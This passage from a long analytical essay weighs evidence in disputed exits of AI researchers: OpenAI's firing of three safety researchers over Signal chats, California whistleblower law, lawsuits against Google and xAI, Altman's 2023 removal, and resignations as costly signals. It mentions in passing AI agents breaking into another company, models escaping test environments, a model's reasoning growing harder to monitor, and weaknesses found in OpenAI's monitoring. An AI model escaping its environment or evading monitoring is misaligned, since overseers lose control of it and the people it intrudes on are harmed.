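Balesni first said only that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him because it put its near-term interests ahead of safety. He later said the reason was "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). It is unclear whether someone at OpenAI told him this or he inferred it. A manager's statement would be much stronger evidence than his inference.

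### OpenAI's memo and statement of 9 October

OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo, which it shared with TechCrunch, and a public statement on X the next day. In the memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to AI safety, denied retaliation, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations to place outside auditors inside OpenAI, keep its most advanced models monitorable, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts.

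The denial rules out safety concerns as a motive but not a dispute about how the three dealt with outsiders, and OpenAI's other comments did not settle the question. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. This most naturally implies that such sharing was part of the misconduct, although OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to *Fortune*. The word "beyond" comes from a reporter's paraphrase, so the difference between the two accounts supports only weak conclusions.

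TechCrunch also asked which policies the three had broken, how the company had dismissed them, and how it protected staff who raised concerns. OpenAI did not answer directly. It could have named a policy without revealing a technical secret, and that would have helped its case, although its lawyers may have advised against it.

OpenAI said publicly that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News). The researchers had written a day earlier that the policies were still taking shape. Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but had not settled its rules on what METR could see. A dated copy of the policies would show how clear they were in August.

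### Phones and disappearing messages

Later in October the *Journal* published a much fuller account, which Hindustan Times republished on the 23rd as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). OpenAI's security team had called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Free Press Journal's summary, the investigation reportedly began after the Astra article, which OpenAI treated as a possible leak.

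The security team was interested in messages to Ryan Greenblatt, a former chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt had written an article urging AI companies not to adopt designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. Balesni posted a link to it in OpenAI's internal chat and later sent the company's executives his own similar proposal. He then shared the proposal with Greenblatt, with OpenAI's authorisation and the confidential parts removed, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, an Italian summary of the *Journal*'s report.

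Korbak had a different connection to Greenblatt, whom METR had taken on to speed up its analysis of the agents' logs. Korbak messaged him on Signal. Some of their contact was therefore part of the investigation that OpenAI had commissioned. But OpenAI had limited the information METR could see, and the investigation would not have entitled Korbak to tell Greenblatt what OpenAI had decided to withhold.

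According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI's theory is that the researchers gave Greenblatt sensitive information and that he gave it to The Information. Greenblatt, who now works at METR, says he received no sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni and passed none to the publication.

Greenblatt knows whether he spoke to a reporter, so his denial is better evidence than a supporter's would be. But a leaker would probably deny it too, and Greenblatt and OpenAI may disagree about what counts as sensitive. For example, OpenAI might consider a remark that Astra's reasoning was getting harder to read a trade secret, even if Greenblatt thought it was common knowledge.

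Many other people could have been the source. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that, before OpenAI restricted access, anyone who could read its main code repository could also see technical details of many projects, including some unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It is not public whether Astra's design details were in one of those. If hundreds of people could see the details, the fact that Balesni and Korbak knew them is very weak evidence that either of them was the source.

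Press summaries disagree about whether Wang took part in the Signal messages. Punto Informatico connects only Balesni and Korbak with them and says Wang was dismissed over the email. Free Press Journal says the security team found that "some of them" had been messaging Greenblatt, while other coverage attributes the chats to all three. If Wang's own account and Punto Informatico's are right, the *Journal*'s headline, which blames the chats for the researchers' dismissals, fits her case poorly.

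### What a deleted message can prove

OpenAI found that Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete new messages from both phones after a certain time. Either person in a Signal chat can turn on this timer. There are ordinary reasons to use it, although it is the most suspicious-looking detail in the case.

People who handle sensitive information often turn the timer on so that a thief or hacker who gets into their phone finds nothing. Researchers who worry about foreign spies would naturally do the same, and some people set it for every conversation. Greenblatt himself may have turned it on. Someone who wanted to pass on secrets would also have good reason to use it, because it destroys the proof.

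How suspicious an outsider should be depends on how common the habit is. Suppose 80 out of 100 innocent safety researchers who talk to outside colleagues on Signal use the timer, and 90 out of 100 who leak secrets do. Finding the timer on would then be only weak evidence of leaking. If only 10 out of 100 innocent researchers used it, a leaker would be nine times as likely as an innocent researcher to have it on, and finding it would deserve serious attention. The real figures are not public. OpenAI could have roughly estimated how common the habit was by checking the phones of staff it did not suspect, but nothing in the reporting suggests that it did.

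It would also help to know when someone turned the timer on. A timer set in early 2025 would look like a habit, but one set in the first week of September 2026, just after the Astra article appeared, would look more like an attempt to hide something. METR published its report on 26 August, according to a letter from the Office of Congressman Greg Casar, so in Korbak's case, messages to Greenblatt in July and August are easier to explain as part of the investigation than later ones.

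The absence of the messages does not indicate whether Korbak shared secrets. Without them, OpenAI cannot quote any secret he may have sent, and he cannot show that he sent only what his job required.

Korbak might also have broken a rule without leaking anything. Companies often require staff to discuss work on systems that keep records, partly because a court or regulator may later ask for the records. If OpenAI had such a rule, using disappearing messages for METR business would have violated it whatever the messages contained. OpenAI could then fairly say that he had mishandled information, even if he had never disclosed any secrets. That would be a much less serious offence than leaking, and it would raise the question of how many other employees discussed work on Signal and kept their jobs.

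### The letter from Congress, 29 October

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, then wrote to Sam Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

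Among other things, the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answers could help outsiders judge whether the company's treatment of the three was unusual.

The letter contains no new evidence about the firings. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and accepted in their opening sentence that OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with a safety group. OpenAI disputes that reason, and the researchers only partly support it. The lawmakers appear to have relied on press reports, which would mean the letter is not independent evidence of the phone inspections or the Signal chats.

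Companies are not legally required to answer letters from individual members of Congress. Casar had already written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident in August, and the company replied by referring him to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside assessments, according to his office's follow-up letter. In a statement from his office, Casar complained that OpenAI was unwilling to give members the information they had requested. The later letter, as Constantin describes it, adds that OpenAI's August reply left out the employees' ignored warnings.

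Constantin's article appeared two weeks before the deadline, so it cannot show whether OpenAI answered. The October accounts by Bot Mutiny and Punto Informatico do not mention a lawsuit, a complaint to a regulator, or a public response from the committees that received the researchers' letter. These omissions are weak evidence that none exists, because OpenAI could reply to Congress privately, committees can deliberate for months, and a fired employee can wait a long time before suing.

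### What the two sides accept and dispute

The table treats a point as accepted if one side has stated it and the coverage from October shows no denial by the other.

| | Accepted or uncontested | Disputed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firings | OpenAI dismissed all three after an investigation into sensitive information | Whether they broke its rules, and whether their safety work played a part | Which rules and what information |
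| Korbak and METR | Dealing with METR was part of his job | Whether the way he did it was misconduct | What OpenAI allowed him to tell METR |
| The Signal chats | Korbak messaged Greenblatt on Signal | Whether Greenblatt received anything sensitive | What the messages contained, and who set the timer and when |
| The Astra article | The Information published details that OpenAI regarded as a possible leak | Whether they came from the researchers through Greenblatt | OpenAI's evidence for the connection |
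| Wang and the email | She opened an executive's email | Whether this justified firing her | What the email was about, and OpenAI's version of events |
| Balesni's proposal | He shared a version with Greenblatt | Whether his outside contacts broke the rules | Who authorised the sharing, and the text they approved |

OpenAI's account has grown more specific since 1 October, though mostly through the *Journal*'s reporting rather than the company's signed statements. The public first heard about a safety organisation, then about misconduct that went beyond sharing with evaluators, and finally about a named outsider and a press leak. These descriptions are compatible, because Greenblatt worked with METR, but they differ in emphasis. OpenAI's account included the phrase "pattern of misconduct" and the word "accessing" from the first day. "Accessing" fits Wang's email better than it fits the Signal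 chats, which suggests that OpenAI already had her case in mind and did not add the email later to make up for weak evidence.

The researchers' account has changed less, but it has become more detailed. Bot Mutiny's report on their letter does not mention phones or Signal. If the letter left them out, the three gave an incomplete account of an investigation in which the security team had asked to see their private messages. They may have left them out on legal advice, or because they thought readers would misunderstand the timer. By the time of the letter from Congress, they were saying that they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. That claim is broader than denying a particular leak, and riskier, because a single confidential document sent to an outsider would disprove it.

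### A company enforcing its rules in a security crisis

OpenAI had good reason to tighten security in the summer of 2026. Its agents had broken into another company, and employees had complained for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of its technology too easily. In August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, AsiaOne reported. On 1 September, details of an important new design appeared in the press.

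A responsible company would have investigated, and its security staff would have started with people who knew about the design, objected to it, and were in touch with outsiders who also objected. They found employees discussing work with one of those outsiders on personal phones, using messages that nobody could recover. They also found a colleague who still had access to an executive's email after she no longer needed it. Well-intentioned employees can still expose a secret, and a company that overlooks a breach because it likes the motive will find it hard to punish the next person. Managers who could not establish what information had left the company might reasonably decide that they could no longer trust the people involved with their most valuable research.

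On 13 October the Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Free Press Journal places the arrest weeks before the firings, but it was announced almost two weeks after them, so the arrest cannot have been a public reason for the firings. It does make OpenAI's general worry about its own staff look well founded.

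OpenAI's later conduct gives this reading some support. It praised the three researchers and endorsed their recommendations. In late October, Punto Informatico reported that METR had recently disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. A company determined to shut out its evaluators would have had less reason to allow that work, although METR may have done it before the firings.

This reading lacks a named rule and a named secret. Anyone who accepts it also has to explain why a mistake that Wang says she reported within minutes required dismissal rather than a warning.

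### A company removing people who worked with evaluators

The other reading is that what the three were doing before anyone examined their phones would have made them likely targets for any manager who wanted fewer obstacles. Korbak was the main technical contact for an outside body investigating one of OpenAI's most embarrassing failures. Balesni was trying to persuade executives to give up a design that made a valuable model perform better. CNBC reported that all three had posted on X in September about safety or about slowing the race to build more powerful systems.

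On this reading, the Astra article gave OpenAI an occasion to look for offences, and it found a different one for each researcher. It fired Korbak over how he talked to an organisation it had appointed him to talk to. It fired Balesni although he had asked permission and removed the confidential parts. It fired Wang over access it had granted and then failed to withdraw. None of the three received a written explanation, which made each accusation harder to answer, and colleagues learned that contact with outside experts could get them fired. OpenAI had answered Congress by pointing to independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research, so it gained credibility from outside scrutiny while punishing staff who had helped make that scrutiny possible.

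OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because extra safety and security work can delay new models and the company was considering a huge public share sale. The *New York Times* had just reported that executives set aside earlier warnings because they wanted tests finished in time for a release. Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his 2024 firing describes a similar sequence.

But an honest leak investigation would also have looked first at critics who worked closely with outsiders, so the fact that OpenAI dismissed them is weaker evidence than it seems. The resemblance to Aschenbrenner's case is also ambiguous, since OpenAI might simply have enforced a strict rule about outside sharing both times. The theory would be much stronger if OpenAI had let off other employees who used disappearing messages or kept access they no longer needed.

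Both readings could be true. Managers may have sincerely believed that the three had broken the rules, and also been more willing to believe it, or to punish it severely, because the researchers were a nuisance.

### The document that would help most

The most useful document would be the security team's investigation report, in the version OpenAI's managers had when they decided on the dismissals. It should record what started the investigation, whose phones and accounts the team examined, which rule each researcher broke, and what evidence connected them to the Astra article.

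The report would strongly support the enforcement reading if it identified a confidential file that Greenblatt should not have had, or showed that the team had examined everyone with access to the design and treated similar breaches alike. The retaliation reading would be hard to reject if the team had looked only at people who dealt with outside evaluators, found no disclosure, and relied instead on a message timer and an unrevoked email password. The written policy on talking to METR would show whether Korbak broke a rule, but not why OpenAI chose to fire him for it.

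Someone who already wanted the three gone could have written the report to justify the decision. Its date, its earlier drafts and the original request to open the investigation would therefore matter. OpenAI could let an independent lawyer review these and publish a short finding without exposing Astra's design or the contents of an executive's email.

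## Have courts, inquiries or sworn testimony settled such disputes?

Lawsuits have rarely shown outsiders why a lab fired someone, even though they can force a company to hand over its emails and make its managers answer questions under oath. No court appears to have decided, after hearing the evidence, whether a leading AI company fired a researcher for raising concerns. Court papers have still revealed a good deal about two such dismissals, at Google and xAI, and even more about OpenAI's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

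### How a California court tests the reason for a firing

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting a suspected violation of a law or regulation. The report can go to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, so an internal memo can qualify. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation, but doesn't have to be right.

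Section 1102.6 divides the burden of proof as SB 53 does. The employee must first show that retaliation was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

The legislature added section 1102.6 in 2003, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Some courts kept using an older method from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court discrimination case. Under that method, the employee first shows that they made a protected report, that the employer then punished them, and that the two are linked. The employer responds with evidence of a legitimate reason. The employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext.

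The Supreme Court of California rejected the older method for these cases in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022). Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop. Lawson also often missed his sales targets, and some months later the supervisor and his boss recommended firing him. A federal judge ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson had too little evidence that PPG was using his poor performance as a pretext.

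Justice Kruger wrote that Lawson did not have to prove pretext. Courts using the older method assume that an employer has one true reason and try to find it, which works badly when managers have several. Under section 1102.6, an employee can win even if the company's stated reason is genuine, as long as retaliation also contributed. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated against Lawson, because a federal appeals court had asked it only which test to use.

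Under the older method, Dana would have to prove that the laptop was not the real reason for her dismissal. Under section 1102.6, she could concede that the laptop was one reason and try to show that the memo was another. If she succeeded, the lab would need strong evidence that it would have fired her without the memo, such as records of firing people who copied similar documents and had never complained.

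Employers can still win under the newer test, sometimes without a trial. SHRM's *Terminated employee cannot bring whistleblower retaliation claim to trial* describes an analyst who sued Sacramento County, claiming it had fired her for reporting that her work was below her job classification. An appeals court took account of *Lawson* and still ruled for the county.

### Evidence of pretext

Dana would still benefit from showing that the lab's reason was false, because a jury could infer that the lab was hiding a worse one. Most of the usual evidence also has an innocent explanation.

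| Evidence | In Dana's case | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The lab fired her weeks after the memo | Security happened to find the copied file then |
| Changing reasons | The lab blamed the laptop in May and her poor work a year later | Both were true, and the first spokesperson mentioned only one |
| Lighter treatment of others | Two colleagues who copied documents got warnings | Their documents were less sensitive |
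| Skipped procedures | Nobody interviewed her before the decision | The managers feared she would copy more files |
| Earlier reviews | Her managers praised her until she wrote the memo | The breach was new |
| Managers' own words | One wrote that she was "becoming a problem" | He was writing about the laptop |

Outsiders usually know the timing of a dismissal, but timing is one of the weaker kinds of evidence. California courts have generally held that timing alone does not prove pretext once an employer has offered evidence of a legitimate reason. Evidence that the employer treated colleagues more lightly for the same conduct is more persuasive, but it is in personnel files.

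A court deciding whether the stated reason for a dismissal was a pretext asks whether the employer honestly believed it, not whether it was wise or correct. Suppose a lab fired Dana because her managers sincerely believed that she had copied instructions for defeating its safeguards, but the file contained no such instructions. Their reason would be mistaken, but it wouldn't be a pretext. A win for the lab therefore wouldn't show that Dana did what it accused her of.

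### Why cases often end without an answer

Early in an employee's lawsuit, the company can ask the judge to throw it out. The judge then assumes that the employee's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If the lawsuit survives this stage, the employee has not yet proved any of those allegations.

In September 2025, a federal judge let former Google employees proceed with a claim that the company fired them for protesting against its business with Israel and alleged discrimination against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim workers. According to Bloomberg's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers' Retaliation Claim* (2025), she thought the claim needed more factual development. She dismissed their state-law claims. Neither decision established why Google fired them.

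Many employees agreed when they joined the company to take disputes to arbitration, so a private arbitrator decides them instead of a judge or jury. The hearings are normally closed, and the testimony and documents don't go into a public court file. Since the losing side has little right to appeal, courts seldom publish an opinion describing the evidence. If an employee files a public lawsuit first and the company persuades the court to send it to arbitration, the public can read the accusation but will probably never see the evidence for or against it.

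Settlements also keep evidence private. They don't prove either side right, because a company may pay to avoid legal costs, embarrassing emails or the risk of losing, and an employee may accept because a trial is years away. The wording of the dismissal doesn't indicate who was right either. Bloomberg Law's *Google Settles White Male Ex-Executive's Bias, Harassment Suit* (2024) reports that a former managing director who alleged harassment and retaliation withdrew his case after an undisclosed settlement. The judge dismissed it "with prejudice", which means he cannot bring it again. Bloomberg's *X Corp. Settles Gender Bias Suit From Musk's Takeover of Twitter* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed a discrimination suit over the Twitter layoffs "without prejudice" after a settlement whose terms are also confidential.

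### Satrajit Chatterjee and Google

Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, in March 2022. His team had tested an AI method for arranging the components of a computer chip. Other Google researchers presented the method as better than human experts in a 2021 *Nature* paper, but Chatterjee and several colleagues wrote a rival paper reporting that older techniques did better. Google refused to publish the rival paper. Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings* relayed the first reports of the dismissal, including that the researchers had hoped to take the matter to Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

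Chatterjee sued that May, and the case has made much more of the dispute public. Bohm Law Group's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) sets out his sworn account. He alleges that Google's claims about the chip method were fraudulent and could mislead both Alphabet's shareholders and an unnamed company that was discussing a $120 million cloud computing deal. Google had given him a written warning the year before it fired him. His lawyers quote a February 2022 email in which a Google employee relations director explained that he had made "baseless claims of fraud and academic misconduct" against colleagues.

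In most disputed dismissals, the company denies that the employee's concerns played any part. But Chatterjee's lawyers claim that Google has admitted, in a sworn declaration, that it disciplined and then fired him for raising concerns about fraud. If they have described the declaration fairly, the main question is now whether Chatterjee had reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law, rather than why Google fired him. If he did, section 1102.5 would protect him even if his accusation turned out to be wrong.

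*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) defends the chip method and gives Google's side. All three helped write the *Nature* paper, so they are not neutral, but they quote sworn declarations from the court file. According to a Google investigator, Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Chatterjee swears he never said he lacked evidence. Notes taken at the interview would be more useful than either statement.

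The two sides also disagree about the committee that rejected the rival paper. Its chair, Jon Orwant, declared that the experiments did not support the paper's conclusions. Goldie and colleagues call the committee independent, but Chatterjee points out that Orwant reported up to Jeff Dean, who co-wrote the work the rival paper criticized. That is a good reason to doubt the committee's independence, but it doesn't show that the committee was wrong.

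The timing helps Chatterjee, if his account of it is right. The committee announced its decision on 23 March 2022, and he replied that he would go to the chief executive and the board. He alleges that on 23 May a vice president asked for permission to fire him. That date must be a slip for 23 March, the day of his threat, since he filed the lawsuit on 6 May. But he makes the allegation "upon information and belief", which means that he believes it without knowing it first-hand. Employee relations had also contacted him on 14 March about a new complaint, so Google could argue that it was already considering his conduct.

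In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively rejected Google's attempt to end Chatterjee's whistleblower lawsuit. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported Google's argument that the dispute was "a disagreement between scientists" and therefore an internal matter. Chung replied that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of suspected illegal conduct. Google had earlier won dismissal of other claims. Chung had to assume Chatterjee's allegations were true, so he did not find that Google had committed fraud or retaliated. No verdict appears to have followed, and the public record does not make clear whether or how the case ended.

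The scientific argument has continued separately from the lawsuit. According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* investigated criticisms of the paper, found in the authors' favour, and published an addendum in September 2024. Outside researchers who tried to reproduce the method had reported weaker results. The Google authors reply that those researchers skipped the training on earlier chips that makes the method work, and used a twentieth as many processes to gather its experience. Settling whether the method works would not settle the lawsuit. Chatterjee could have had reasonable cause for suspicion even if he was wrong about the method, and a flawed method would not prove that the paper was fraudulent.

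### Devin Kim and xAI

On 9 June 2026, Devin Kim sued xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, and SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the filing two days later. The details are allegations from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight wrote and signed.

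Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and was promoted that December to lead its research tools. He says he then began complaining that the company neglected safety, and in particular that Grok might help someone build a bomb or a biological weapon. His manager, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly told him that "AI safety is useless". In June 2025 Kim started a study of Grok's political and racial bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. The next month Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time. In August he sent a report on discrimination to the legal department, and Ba received a copy.

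On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Elon Musk on the project. By Kim's account, Musk mentioned asking Ba to name a single rubric used to evaluate xAI's models, and said Ba couldn't. Ba fired Kim the following Monday, in the week of a planned demonstration to the company's leaders, saying the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the firing, but Ba made Kim end the call.

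These dates favour Kim, but they also fit a motive that has little to do with safety. If Ba knew about the conversation with Musk, he may have wanted to remove a subordinate who was making him look incompetent in front of the owner. Kim's lawyers also allege that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. A jury could find that several of these motives contributed to the firing, and under section 1102.6 Kim needs only one of them to be retaliation for a protected report.

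The allegation of changing reasons is weaker than it first appears. Kim's lawyers write in their introduction that Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations" in the meeting, but in their detailed account of it, Ba says only that the project was not working out and that Kim and xAI should go separate ways. The changing reasons come from a later conversation between Ba and Hendrycks, which Hendrycks described to Kim by phone that night. Hendrycks is therefore the most important witness, and his testimony would be much better evidence than Kim's report of what he said.

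Kim may also have trouble showing that he reported illegal conduct. His lawyers cite a federal law against distributing information about weapons to people who intend violence, consumer protection laws, and a passage in California's Government Code under which AI systems "should" not discriminate. That passage reads more like a statement of policy than a rule a company can break. They also allege that Ba misdescribed a model to avoid safety tests required in the European Union, which seems more clearly illegal, but they do not claim that Kim reported it. What he did report may still be enough, because he needs only reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation.

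Neither xAI nor SpaceX appears to have publicly explained in detail why Ba fired Kim, and no ruling on Kim's claims appears to have been reported by early December 2026. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer or challenge it. Any answer should be in the Santa Clara County court's file, under case number 26CV495445.

Before the lawsuit, outsiders could easily have thought Kim had resigned. *xAI sued for firing an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* quotes his X post of 3 October 2025, in which he wrote "September was my last month at xAI!" and praised the tools his team had built.

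### Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI

Altman's removal is the best documented dismissal at a leading AI lab. He was the chief executive, not a researcher who disagreed with his managers, so the case is a poor guide to how labs treat internal critics. But it shows how public evidence about a dismissal can grow over several years.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, so outsiders could tell that the directors no longer trusted him, but not which statements they thought were misleading. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned five days later, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

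OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the evidence behind it. By that account, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that Altman's removal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". If the summary is accurate, a hidden financial scandal is unlikely. But the summary leaves open whether Altman misled the directors, and conduct that does not require removal might still justify it.

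Two months later, former director Helen Toner gave some examples in a podcast. She said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board's chair stood by the review. Toner's claims were specific enough to check, but she had lost her seat in the dispute and was not under oath.

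In October 2025, lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, questioned its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, under oath. He described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors and said much of its material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved. A reader commenting on *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a copy posted online, found it strange that Sutskever did not know who was paying his lawyers and assumed it was OpenAI. That arrangement might have led him to favour the company, but his testimony reflected badly on Sam Altman.

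Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed he had accused Altman in the memo of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. According to Reuters, he had been considering action for at least a year before the vote, so he is unlikely to have acted on a single incident. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

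Murati, who was behind much of the memo, testified that Altman told one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself honest (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

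These witnesses are less independent than their number suggests. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and Toner and McCauley read Sutskever's memo. But the directors' own dealings with Altman, such as not hearing about ChatGPT in advance, are separate evidence. It is now well established that several people who worked closely with Altman distrusted him before the removal, and that the board did not invent its phrase about candour as an excuse on the day.

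People still dispute whether Altman lied, whether his conduct justified removing him, and how much safety concerns influenced the decision. McCauley said the directors doubted their oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. That seems to conflict with WilmerHale's conclusion, but the directors could have thought each product safe enough and still worried about supervising a chief executive they couldn't believe.

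The trial did not settle whether Altman was honest or whether the board was wrong to remove him, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A review commissioned by the company can draw on the best evidence, because investigators may be able to read every email and interview people who would never speak to a reporter. But the company usually decides what they investigate and how much of the result to publish. WilmerHale's lawyers probably know more about Altman's removal than anyone who watched the trial, but outsiders have only the company's summary, released after it had reinstated him. A published report with its evidence attached would deserve much more weight.

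Sworn testimony is more reliable than an interview because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can question the witness. Murati's description of how Altman treated her is strong evidence. But witnesses can still misremember, or contradict one another, as Chatterjee and Google's investigator do.

Documents from the time are often better still, because the people who wrote them did not yet know what they would need to prove. But they can mislead when only one side chose the extracts. Chatterjee's lawyers quote a 2020 email in which Anna Goldie, one of the lead researchers on the chip method, wrote that the team lacked evidence on whether it worked for other kinds of chips, and that "it seems safest not to make claims either way". The lawyers present this as deliberately withholding information from a customer. Goldie could equally have been declining to claim something she had not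 tested, and the rest of the thread might show which reading is right.

A court's finding after a trial normally deserves the most weight, because both sides can present evidence and challenge the other's. But it covers only the question the court had to decide. If a jury found for Kim on his whistleblower claim, it would have concluded that retaliation probably contributed to his dismissal and that xAI had not proved it would have fired him anyway. If the jury found for xAI, it might have believed that Ba had good reason to fire him, or only that the dangers Kim warned about did not involve any violation of law.

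## What does a voluntary resignation reveal?

A researcher who resigns can usually tell outsiders why, so outsiders rarely need a lawsuit to find out. The researcher also chooses when to leave and what to give up, and both choices can indicate how strongly they believe the reasons they give.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for about two years, resigned in February 2026 on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in a *New York Times* essay that she was leaving over OpenAI's advertising strategy, and the date made her objection easy to identify. In a dismissal, the employer picks the date, which may fall during several disputes.

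Good timing also attracts attention. According to Gizmodo, Coxon told Wired that his September 2026 announcement broke through because of "a question of timing", since AI models had recently escaped from several test environments. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that sceptics noticed the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. Coxon said he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response" (ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026)). He presumably wanted some response, since he spoke to a national newspaper beforehand, though perhaps nothing like the one he got. His reasons may still be true even though he planned the publicity.

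### Costly signals

A researcher who was merely bored could easily claim to be leaving over safety, but giving up something valuable is harder to fake. Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals a quality in a person because people without that quality would find the action too hard to copy. Michael Spence's classic example, from 1973, was education. An employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the degree too hard to be worth getting.

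Suppose two researchers at Dana's lab, Asha and Ben, each have $400,000 of equity that vests in two months, and both say they want to leave over safety. Ben is just bored and will stay two more months for the money. Asha believes her work is helping to cause a disaster and can't bear to continue. An outsider can tell from their departure dates who meant it if Asha leaves now and Ben waits, but not if both leave the day after the equity vests.

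Coxon's departure looks more like Asha's. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any equity vests, and he told Axios that he left after four. Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion, so even a small holding could have been worth a lot. Others who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably kept their vested stock.

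It is hard to say how much he gave up. Axios gave no value for the grant, and two more months would have earned him only the first part of it. He also still holds OpenAI equity, which probably made the loss easier to bear. The dates are also in dispute, since paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined Anthropic in July and critics who say he lasted six weeks. If those dates are right, his first equity was more than two months away.

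The sacrifice also countered the suspicion that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His OpenAI shares do little to undermine that claim, because he criticised OpenAI in the same post.

So there is decent evidence that Coxon had a strong reason to leave and believed what he wrote. But his main reason may not be the one he gave, since people also give up money because they are exhausted, have fallen out with a manager, or have a new employer who promised to make up the loss. Even if he was sincere, he could be wrong about AI.

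A researcher who resigns can also give up influence. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team when he resigned in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026. Each lost a say in how a leading lab handled safety. Coxon had less influence to lose. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman) describes Coxon as relatively junior.

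### What Coxon claimed and how Anthropic answered

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, though ABC News wrongly called him a safety researcher. He was therefore well placed to report what the people building the models say to one another, but less so to judge the safety team's work.

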